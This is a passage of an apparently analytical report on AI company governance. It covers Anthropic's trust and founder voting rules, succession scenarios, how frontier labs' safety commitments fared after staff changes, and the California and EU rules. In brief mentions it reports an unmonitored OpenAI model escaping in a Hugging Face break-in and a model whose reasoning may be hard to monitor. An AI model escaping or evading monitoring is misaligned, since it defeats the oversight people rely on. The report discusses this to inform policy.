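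If only Class A votes count, an override needs 85% of them. The founders own at least a tenth of the Class A shares, which is close to enough to block an override on its own. If the threshold were 85% of all shares rather than votes cast, it would be nearly impossible to reach at a listed company, because many small shareholders never vote.

Mowshowitz's reading suggests that the founders' votes count in some form, and that employees' votes can make up the rest of the number needed. If so, the threat to the trust's independence has shifted since 2023, when critics worried mainly about Amazon, Google and the venture capital firms. Amazon and Google now hold mostly non-voting shares, and Anthropic's leaders and employees are best placed to overrule the trust.

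More broadly, critics doubt whether the trustees would ever defy shareholders who could abolish their powers. The trustees are not known to have publicly opposed any company decision. This is weak evidence that they would submit, since trustees who approved of how Amodei ran Anthropic would have behaved the same way. But it also means nobody can point to a case in which the trust led to an outcome that investors disliked.

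The designers meant the trust to balance profit against the mission, so the lack of a clash with investors does not show that it has failed. John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped design it, has argued that the trustees, like the directors, must ensure that the company combines profit with its mission. Anthropic defended the failsafe by saying that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (a Reuters story), Anthropic similarly says in its prospectus that it plans for the end of the Class T stock in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

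The case for some kind of override is fairly strong, since without one nobody could correct trustees who chose badly and then elected people like themselves. Fried and Reiter have much the same worry about mission guardians in general. But this doesn't justify keeping the override's terms secret, because an investor or employee who wants to know whether the trust could survive a fight needs the exact threshold and the list of votes that count.

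Daniela Amodei's place on the board's nominating committee has also drawn attention. She is Anthropic's president, chairs its board and is the chief executive's sister. Stock exchange rules normally require such a committee to consist of independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. The trust makes the final choice for its own four seats, so she cannot impose a candidate on it. But the trustees all have other work, and a committee that finds and interviews the candidates can influence whom they consider.

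### How a founder leaves the controlling group

A majority of the founders in the LLC decides how to vote the Class F share. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story based on an early copy of the prospectus, a founder can lose membership in any of these ways:

- resigning from the company
- dying
- selling too many shares
- removal for "cause", which in contracts of this kind usually means serious misconduct

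The plan provides for successors, who are ranked in advance on a confidential list. Confidentiality avoids an open contest among colleagues who hope to be chosen, and lets the founders change their minds without embarrassing anyone. But public shareholders do not know who might one day help direct a majority of the votes.

This arrangement still differs a good deal from inheritance. At SpaceX, Musk's special shares can pass to his relatives and keep their ten votes each. An Anthropic founder's relatives inherit Class A shares worth billions of dollars, but those shares have one vote each and do not give the relatives a place in the LLC.

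If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes support a proposal, so do 60% of the Class F votes, and it passes with 60% of the total. Public shareholders therefore decide the outcome when, and only when, the founders are deadlocked. With seven members and a yes-or-no question, a deadlock is possible only if someone abstains. It becomes more likely when several people are standing for one board seat, or when the LLC has an even number of members.

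The rule gives the founders a reason to settle their differences in private. But a founder on the losing side who expects the public to agree with them might prefer a deadlock and try to persuade a colleague to abstain.

Lichtenberg writes that the Class F share expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the LLC for 90 days, while the Reuters story counts "co-founders or their successors". If successors count, the founders could in principle preserve the special votes for decades by filling each vacancy. Otherwise, the votes will end within the working lives of the seven founders, who are already well into their careers.

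The rest of this section works through three cases. They assume Delaware's default rules wherever Anthropic's own terms are not public.

### If Dario Amodei dies

1. The board appoints a new chief executive. Six directors remain, and the four whom the trust elected are a majority. They could choose someone without the founders' agreement.
2. In the meantime someone has to run the company. Daniela Amodei is the obvious stand-in because she is already its president, though she would have just lost her brother. Anthropic does not appear to have named an heir in public.
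3. Amodei's board seat is one of the three that the trust does not fill. By default, the remaining directors from that group choose a replacement, so Daniela Amodei and one colleague would pick someone to serve until the next election. The founders' votes would then decide it.
4. The LLC loses a member. If a successor takes his place, it again has seven. If nobody does, any four of the remaining six can direct the Class F share, and a split of three against three hands the decision to Class A shareholders.

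Nobody would need to work out who had inherited control, and the Class F share would keep its 50.1% throughout. A long illness would also do less damage than at SpaceX, because the directors could replace Amodei whenever they judged that he could no longer do the job, and the other founders could still reach a majority without him.

The most likely dispute would be over the choice of successor. The founders might want one of their own, while the trust's directors might prefer an outside manager who had run a very large company. The directors could insist, but their appointee would then have to lead six founders who had not wanted that person. An outsider would probably take the job only after the founders said they would stay.

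### If the trust's directors dismiss him against the founders' wishes

Suppose the trust has filled its four seats and all four of its directors vote to dismiss Amodei. He, his sister and the remaining director vote against.

1. The dismissal takes effect, by four votes to three. The founders' 50.1% of the shareholder votes does not count here, because appointing a chief executive is the board's decision.
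2. Amodei remains a director. The trust did not elect him, so it cannot remove him.
3. The founders look for a way to reverse the vote. They cannot remove the trust's directors. They cannot amend the charter, because the board would have to propose the change first. They could change the bylaws, but the ruling in *Gorman v. Salamone* prevents them from using a bylaw to put an officer in or out of a job.
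4. They appeal to the trustees, who could replace the four directors with people willing to reinstate Amodei. With four trustees in office, three would have to agree.
5. If that fails, they try to override the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading they would need the employees, and if the 85% threshold applies they might need many public shareholders as well.

An empty seat on the trust's side could change the result. The table assumes that the other three seats are full.

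| Trust directors in office | Amodei votes | Amodei stays away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four | 4–3, dismissed | 4–2, dismissed |
| Three | 3–3, keeps his job | 3–2, dismissed |

With only three directors, the trust might be unable to bring a dismissal to a vote. If the quorum is four of the seven seats, Amodei and his two allies could prevent a valid meeting by all staying away. The trustees can avoid this by filling the vacant seat, and any board considering a dismissal would want them to do so first.

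It is also uncertain whether Amodei would keep his vote in the LLC. Because a dismissal is not a resignation, he would probably stay a member unless the company could show cause. A successful accusation of serious misconduct would therefore both justify the dismissal and take one vote away from his side in the next round, so he would have a strong reason to contest it in court.

Anthropic's directors would start from a stronger legal position than OpenAI's did in 2023, because the trustees above them have no shares to protect and can back them publicly. Their practical position might be weaker, though. OpenAI's directors lost the support of an interim chief executive who had supplied much of their evidence. Anthropic's directors would be opposed by founders who include the president, the head of computing and some of the company's best-known researchers. Reuters describes the founders as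 a close-knit group that has stayed together since leaving OpenAI. An outsider who took over would depend on them from the first day.

Amazon and Google could not vote Amodei back in, but they supply much of Anthropic's computing power and could offer jobs to people who left, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's staff. Google would have an extra motive to hire them, since its own AI models compete with Anthropic's.

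OpenAI's employees had no formal say, so they wrote a letter threatening to leave. If Class E votes help to decide an override, Anthropic's employees could reverse a dismissal by legal means. The reasons to doubt that the 745 signatures on OpenAI's letter measured trust in Altman would also apply to those votes.

Some employees might side with the trust, because Anthropic has recruited people who care about its mission. If the directors could show that Amodei had lied to them about a safety problem, they would probably divide the staff. But they would have to show it quickly, because the founders could address the whole company within an hour, while the directors' lawyers would still be deciding which documents the directors could release.

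### If five founders leave

Suppose that five founders leave one at a time over several years, and that no successors take their places.

| Founders in the LLC | Needed to direct the Class F share | Possible even split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | None |
| 6 | 4 | 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 3 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | None |

Each departure tends to concentrate power in the people who stay. At the start, it takes four founders to direct 50.1% of the votes. After four departures, it takes two, who could be Dario and Daniela Amodei. The founders' control would then look much more like one family's than the prospectus, which describes seven stewards, suggests, and that could last as long as all three remaining members stayed.

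The fifth departure leaves two members and starts the countdown. If a third member joins in time, and if successors count, the special votes survive. Otherwise this happens:

1. The Class F share expires after the transition period. Class A shareholders now cast all the general votes and elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose.
2. The trust goes on electing the other four. The Class T share has no expiry date.
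3. The board becomes staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms.

An investor who bought most of the Class A shares could therefore win at most three of the seven seats. If those seats came up for election in different years, winning all three would take three annual elections. Most large American companies have given up staggered boards because staggered terms make directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic has long warned about AI falling into the wrong hands, so it would presumably see the obstacle to a hostile takeover as an advantage.

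The staggered terms might also delay the trust in correcting a bad appointment. Trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director, unless the charter lets them remove one without the usual need to show cause, and the founders could no longer check the trust's decisions during that time.

Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trust would at least have the final say on who runs the company. Without the Class F votes, overriding the trust would be harder to organise because thousands of separate shareholders would have to agree. The prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone not bound by the mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but the public could not enforce them.

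How well the handover works depends on why the founders leave. If they retire over 20 years, the trustees will have time to appoint several generations of directors and approve at least one new chief executive while people who built the company are still there to advise them. If five leave together to start a competitor, as they once left OpenAI, the trust would gain its fullest control over Anthropic about three months later, but many of the researchers might have followed the founders out by then.

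## Which safety commitments survive a change of leadership?

A new leader of a frontier AI developer inherits its stated safety commitments, but several developers have weakened theirs since 2023 under the same leaders. Commitments that depended on a particular person or team have fared worst. Those that a public authority can enforce have held so far, but most are little more than a year old, and no new chief executive has tested them.

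### What holds a commitment in place

A commitment survives a change of leadership if it remains in force, keeps the staff and resources it needs, and binds the company as tightly as before. A company can easily meet only the first condition by leaving a promise on its website long after it has stopped funding the work.

Suppose that keeping a commitment costs the company $c$. The leader values it at $v$ for its own sake, and dropping it would bring an expected penalty $p$ from courts, customers, staff or the press. The leader keeps it when

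$$v + p \ge c$$

A new leader may have a different $v$ from the first day. Competition raises $c$, because a delay does more damage when rivals are close behind. The penalty $p$ depends largely on who besides the leader can enforce the commitment.

| What holds the commitment in place | Example | Who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | Ilya Sutskever arguing for computing power for safety research | That person, by leaving, or anyone who can sideline them |
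| A team | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Management, by reassigning the staff |
| A policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Management, by rewriting it |
| A board committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, as first set up in 2024 | The board |
| An agreement with a public authority | OpenAI's memorandum with California | Both parties together |
| A statute | California's SB 53 | Legislators or the courts |

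A safety commitment that first depends only on a company's board can later be backed by an outside agreement as well. OpenAI's directors could once have abolished its safety committee by themselves, but the company's agreement with California now also supports the committee's powers.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

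The team apparently never got close to the promised share. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati helped decide them. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

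It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and suggested several possible readings. The table shows three of them as percentages of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
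| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

If most of the 20% could come at the end, OpenAI could have given the team 1% a year until July 2026 and still been on schedule. The promised amount is a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so it also shrinks relative to the company's total as that total grows. If the total triples in a year, 5% of the old total is less than 2% of the new one. The New Yorker's figure may therefore be compatible with the weaker readings. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, which makes it hard to believe that managers planned to give it most of the computing power later. The company could still argue that other teams' safety research counts, since it said in the announcement that many teams would contribute.

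Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work afterward, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be right if the team was short of chips in summer and shorter still by winter.

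In May 2024 Sutskever formally left OpenAI. Leike resigned within days and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then told the remaining 25 or so people that it was moving them to other teams. Altman, Murati and McGrew held senior posts both when OpenAI made the pledge and when it dissolved the team. The leadership change that mattered here was within the team, which lost the two leaders who had been the pledge's main defenders.

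The shortage could easily have stayed secret. OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company, which is partly why Kahn's sources stayed anonymous. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was removing it.

### The teams that came after

John Schulman took over the alignment work, then left for Anthropic in August 2024. That October, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team when the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had studied whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. The Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024, lasted until February 2026, when OpenAI made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" and moved the other members elsewhere.

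OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about what happened to the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that specialists within existing teams handle the separate risks, so they disagree mostly about whether this still counts as a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single group below Jain now sees all the risks together.

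Outsiders can check on a named safety team with a budget, but once its staff are scattered, they cannot easily tell whether the company is doing as much safety work as before. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had folded the Superalignment staff into its wider research arm. There is a reasonable case for spreading safety researchers around a company in this way. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may learn of problems sooner and have more influence. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the case seriously while granting that critics had good reason for doubt. Having a separate team also did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI's Preparedness team still existed when the company disclosed the break-in in July.

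### Rules that management can rewrite

OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return (OpenAI, 2023). The policy limited the development and release of models according to how dangerous they were and established the Preparedness team. So the board overhaul did not stop OpenAI from making new commitments, although this one had presumably been in preparation for some time.

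OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, management can accept or reject the advice, and the board's safety committee oversees the decision. A new chief executive could therefore reject every recommendation without changing the policy, and the committee would have to decide whether to object.

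The revision made some requirements stricter. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would now write a report on each model's safeguards as well as its capabilities. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the policy. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

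The head of the Preparedness team, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down without any announcement a few weeks earlier, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. His departure is unlikely to be why the policy loosened, because a policy of this kind takes months to revise and he was probably in charge for most of that time. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions another possible influence. OpenAI had reportedly been cutting the time it spent on safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, one of the company's safety leaders, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

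The framework had its hardest test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI found early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself. In August the company paused some of its training, including its largest run, and in September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. These decisions lost it time against close rivals, so the policy clearly still had some force.

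OpenAI's safety framework did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework and made new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power those runs need. In 2023 the company had promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research and apparently supplied only a small part of that. After the public failure at Hugging Face, the same chief executive accepted a comparable burden on the most important training runs.

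In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company had introduced safety cases by November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. A successor could drop them as easily as the present managers adopted them, except where a law or an agreement requires something similar.

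OpenAI's oldest commitment has faded, though the company never repealed it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. It was still on the company's website in June 2026. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, lists five principles and omits this promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman wrote only that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments and other developers before going further. Insiders told the New Yorker that the charter no longer guides the company.

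The old clause would have been difficult to enforce. OpenAI itself judged which rivals shared its values and how close they were to building AGI, so a leader who didn't want to stop competing could always decide that the conditions had not been met. The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic during the 2023 crisis, but there is no public sign that they were invoking the charter.

Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. This is weaker evidence of a retreat than it appears, because the new statement, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, is nearly identical to the mission in the 2018 charter. The company's agreements with two attorneys general also now contain much more specific safety duties.

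### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the three had shared.

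Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, he took care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

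These accounts can be reconciled. A company can invite an outside investigator and still restrict what staff may hand over, and a conscientious researcher might break such a rule because it seemed to obstruct the investigation. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the rules and the messages said, and on whether OpenAI treated other staff who did the same thing equally, but none of this is public. OpenAI's refusal to be specific may protect confidential information, but it also prevents anyone from checking its account.

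Whichever side is right, the dismissals could weaken OpenAI's other commitments. In their letter, the researchers urged the company to keep its promise to allow in outside safety monitors, and said they feared that its statements about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. If other staff conclude that cooperating closely with an evaluator could get them fired, the promise of outside access will be less effective even if OpenAI never withdraws it. The company had not changed its chief executive, and the people it dismissed were the ones carrying out the commitments.

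### Inflection and xAI

Inflection AI comes closest to a clean test, because its chief executive left and a new one took over immediately. Two months after Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, the new management joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in promising to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Inflection does not appear to have published that framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve companies, and Inflection is not among them.

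Inflection AI's commitment to a safety framework lapsed mainly because the company changed its business. By late 2024 it had stopped competing to build frontier models, which left much less for a framework to cover. Licence-and-hire deals raise a related problem, because the researchers move to the buyer while the start-up's promises stay with a company that may have little use for them. Little was probably lost in this case, since Microsoft had made similar commitments, but another buyer might not have made them.

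Nearly all of xAI's top leaders left, but Elon Musk stayed in control. The company published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but didn't publish it until August, around the time co-founder Igor Babuschkin left. Most of the other co-founders were gone by March 2026. In February 2026, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. If this is accurate, the policy remained in force with few people to carry it out, though one former employee's opinion is weak evidence. The delay also came before most of the departures, so Musk's priorities explain it at least as well as the loss of his colleagues.

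### Weakened by the same leaders

Anthropic's founders were all still at the company when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new policy no longer makes that promise unconditionally. It separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and calls for regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself unilaterally while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused and careless ones did not.

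This is a serious argument, but it could have been made just as well in 2023, when Anthropic already had well-funded rivals. The founders' values had probably not changed much over the next three years, but Anthropic had far more to lose by pausing because it had become one of the leading developers.

In February 2025 Google removed the section of its AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Sundar Pichai had published the list in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, and he was still chief executive when Google removed it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind co-wrote the post explaining the change, which cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. He was one of the DeepMind founders who had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition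 of selling the company to Google in 2014.

### Leadership or competition?

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Commitment | What held it in place | Change of people | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for superalignment | A team and its two leaders | Both leaders left; Altman stayed | Team dissolved; pledge apparently unmet |
| OpenAI: AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment | Teams | One head left, the other changed jobs | Both dissolved |
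| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | A policy | The team's head stepped down; Altman stayed | In force; looser in places, stricter in others |
| OpenAI: stop competing and assist | A charter | Altman stayed | Still posted in June 2026; absent from the new principles |
| OpenAI: outside monitors | Staff and a stated promise | Three researchers dismissed | In force; effect on staff unknown |
| OpenAI: committee's power to halt a release | A board committee and an agreement with California | Several directors came and went | In force |
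| Inflection: safety framework | A public pledge | New chief executive | Apparently never published |
| xAI: safety policy | A policy | Co-founders left; Musk stayed | Published late; little known about how xAI applies it |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | A policy | None | Unconditional promise dropped |
| Google: no weapons or abusive surveillance | A policy | None | Dropped |

Only Inflection's case involves a lasting change of chief executive, so there is almost no direct evidence of what a successor does with inherited commitments. The cases offer more evidence about which kinds of commitment last. Dedicated teams did badly when their heads left. Policies mostly stayed in force, but managers revised them when they became burdensome. The promises that companies dropped or failed to fund tended to be those that required large sacrifices, such as giving up computing power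 or pausing training. Companies have been more willing to keep publishing reports, which is much less demanding.

The reasons companies give point to competition. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter blaming "intense competitive pressure" for making it hard to slow down alone (reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that developers and governments set the pace together. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, so when one lowers its standards, the others gain a reason to lower theirs.

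A company has a motive to prefer this explanation, since blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that its leaders changed their minds. Competition also can't explain everything, because it was already intense when OpenAI adopted the Preparedness Framework in 2023 and when the company paused training in August 2026. In terms of the inequality above, the Hugging Face break-in probably raised both the value managers placed on monitoring and the penalty they expected for neglecting it.

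The two explanations are also connected, because competition makes a commitment harder to keep and the leaders then decide whether it is worth keeping. Sutskever's loss of influence probably hurt the Superalignment team, but it would have mattered less if chips had been plentiful.

The sample could hide a large effect of leadership changes because journalists write mainly about commitments that weaken. Suppose leaders change at the companies responsible for five of 25 commitments, and three of those five weaken. Leaders stay in place for the other 20, and four of those weaken. A change of leader has tripled the risk, from 20% to 60%. But four of the seven weakened commitments weakened under leaders who had stayed, so someone who read only the news would conclude that leadership hardly matters. A better study would list every commitment in force on a certain date and follow them all, including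 those that get no news coverage.

Published policies are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. Anthropic might still pause in a real emergency although it no longer promises to, and OpenAI had a detailed policy in force while it was testing an unmonitored model. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many of the low scores came from vague wording, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", that leaves unclear who has the final say on a pause. A successor can do a great deal under such wording without breaking or revising the policy.

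### What the law requires of a successor

Legal duties bind the company, so a change of chief executive does not interrupt them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above \$500 million in the previous year. Such a company must do the following:

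- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from its internal use of models, and follow it
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons
- publish a report on each new frontier model when releasing it
- report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days

The company writes its own framework, and the law does not set a minimum level of safety. A successor could legally drop a promise to pause, but only by publishing the new text and a justification. Stelling and colleagues found that earlier revisions had sometimes weakened commitments without any clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. The reporting rule should make the two easier to tell apart.

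California can fine a developer up to \$1 million for each violation, including a violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. OpenAI's 2026 revenue is about \$50 billion, so the maximum fine for a single violation equals less than 11 minutes of sales. A company might pay the fine rather than accept a long delay. A public finding that it had broken its own safety rules could hurt it more, especially around a stock market listing.

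The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which on \$50 billion would be \$1.5 billion. Most leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them an accepted way to show that they comply. (Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.)

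Under the code, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office its framework and explain each update. The signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria set in advance. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause therefore has a partial equivalent in Europe, although each company chooses its own criteria. Signatories also commit to giving the people who manage these risks enough staff, money and computing power. If the code had existed in 2023, the Superalignment team could have cited that commitment when managers refused it chips.

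The code could also preserve some of the work Balesni was doing. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that researchers had asked developers to report voluntarily how well people can monitor a model, and that the code turns this report into a filing to the AI Office. OpenAI has to make that filing whoever works there. A successor could withdraw from the code but would then have to convince the Commission in some other way that the company was meeting the Act's requirements.

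OpenAI sets out its legal duties in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework also includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The separation helps regulators find what concerns them, but a future chief executive could also use it to see which promises would be legally safest to drop. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers OpenAI's released models but only some risks from models it uses internally, and the company says it will update the document as its own processes and the rules change.

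SB 53 also bars developers from punishing staff who manage critical safety risks for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A researcher who shares information with METR would probably not get this protection, because METR is a private organisation, even if the company had hired it to investigate. Most of the law's duties also would not initially apply to a new company started by researchers who left a large developer. The company would not have to publish a safety framework under SB 53 until it had trained a large enough model and had more than \$500 million in revenue in a year. Safe Superintelligence still had no revenue two years after Sutskever founded it.

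## Which arrangements make a handover orderly?

A change of leader is orderly if the choice of leader stands, the people who made it record their reasons, the staff know who is in charge, and operations and safety work continue. OpenAI's directors met almost none of these conditions in November 2023. They appointed two interim chief executives and reversed their decision within five days, and they never gave the staff their reasons. Orderliness is a modest standard, since a company can hand over smoothly to a worse leader. A company may also look very orderly only because nobody can challenge its owner.

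The problems at OpenAI may have come from the kind of people who had the power to dismiss the chief executive, or from how those people prepared. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and companies outside AI provide some evidence on both.

### Guardians who do too little or too much

According to Fried and Reiter, a company that gives mission guardians power over its investors relies on three beliefs: that it should benefit society as well as its shareholders, that directors appointed by investors cannot be trusted to see to this, and that self-appointed guardians can. They call these guardians "agents without principals". A board can tie a manager's pay to profit, but nobody can measure a benefit to humanity well enough to reward guardians for producing it.

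Most critics expect people in this position to do too little. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argued after the Altman affair that AI companies need so much cash that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review (2025), adds that employees paid in shares become "superstakeholders" and care more about profit than the mission. It concludes that drift towards profit may be inevitable.

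Fried and Reiter acknowledge this danger and add the opposite one. Guardians who answer to nobody may start a fight that hurts investors and leaves the mission worse off. They call this "double trouble" and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the first company where they think it happened.

### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share control. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran finance and operations, while an eleven-member board oversaw the social mission, brand integrity and charitable giving. Unilever filled two of the board's seats. The other nine directors chose one another, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

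For about 20 years, the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008, according to the directors, their objections persuaded Unilever to keep a factory open in Waterbury, Vermont.

In July 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's decided, against Unilever's wishes, to end sales in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. Ben & Jerry's told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to the announcement that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors then told NBC News that this did not reflect their position. Ben & Jerry's therefore had two conflicting policies on the same day, each from people with some legal claim to set policy.

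At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring the rights to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. The directors' attempt to end the sales had made them much harder to stop. The directors sued Unilever in July, settled in December, and sued again in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out that settlement.

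Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws, adding a retroactive nine-year term limit that made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues ineligible to serve. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 Mittal and her former colleagues asked a court for permission to challenge the changes. If the changes stand, a new bylaw will have unseated directors whom the owner supposedly could not remove. Fried and Reiter point out, however, that for more than four years everyone had behaved as if the directors were unaccountable.

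The damage to Unilever's investors is harder to establish than the failure of the boycott. Fried and Reiter write that almost \$10 billion of market value disappeared very quickly. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at \$20 billion to \$26 billion. But Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive left, although a news headline in their footnotes links his departure to a "GSK debacle" (a failed bid for a drug company's consumer business) and the arrival of an activist investor.

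Ben & Jerry's had no quick way to settle whether selling ice cream in a disputed territory was a matter of mission or of operations. OpenAI could face a similar argument over what counts as a safety and security issue, because its directors must ignore shareholders' interests on those issues. Fried and Reiter note that the attorneys general count every action and decision of the Safety and Security Committee's members as such an issue, but people could still disagree about matters the committee has not taken up.

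### OpenAI and Anthropic as repeats

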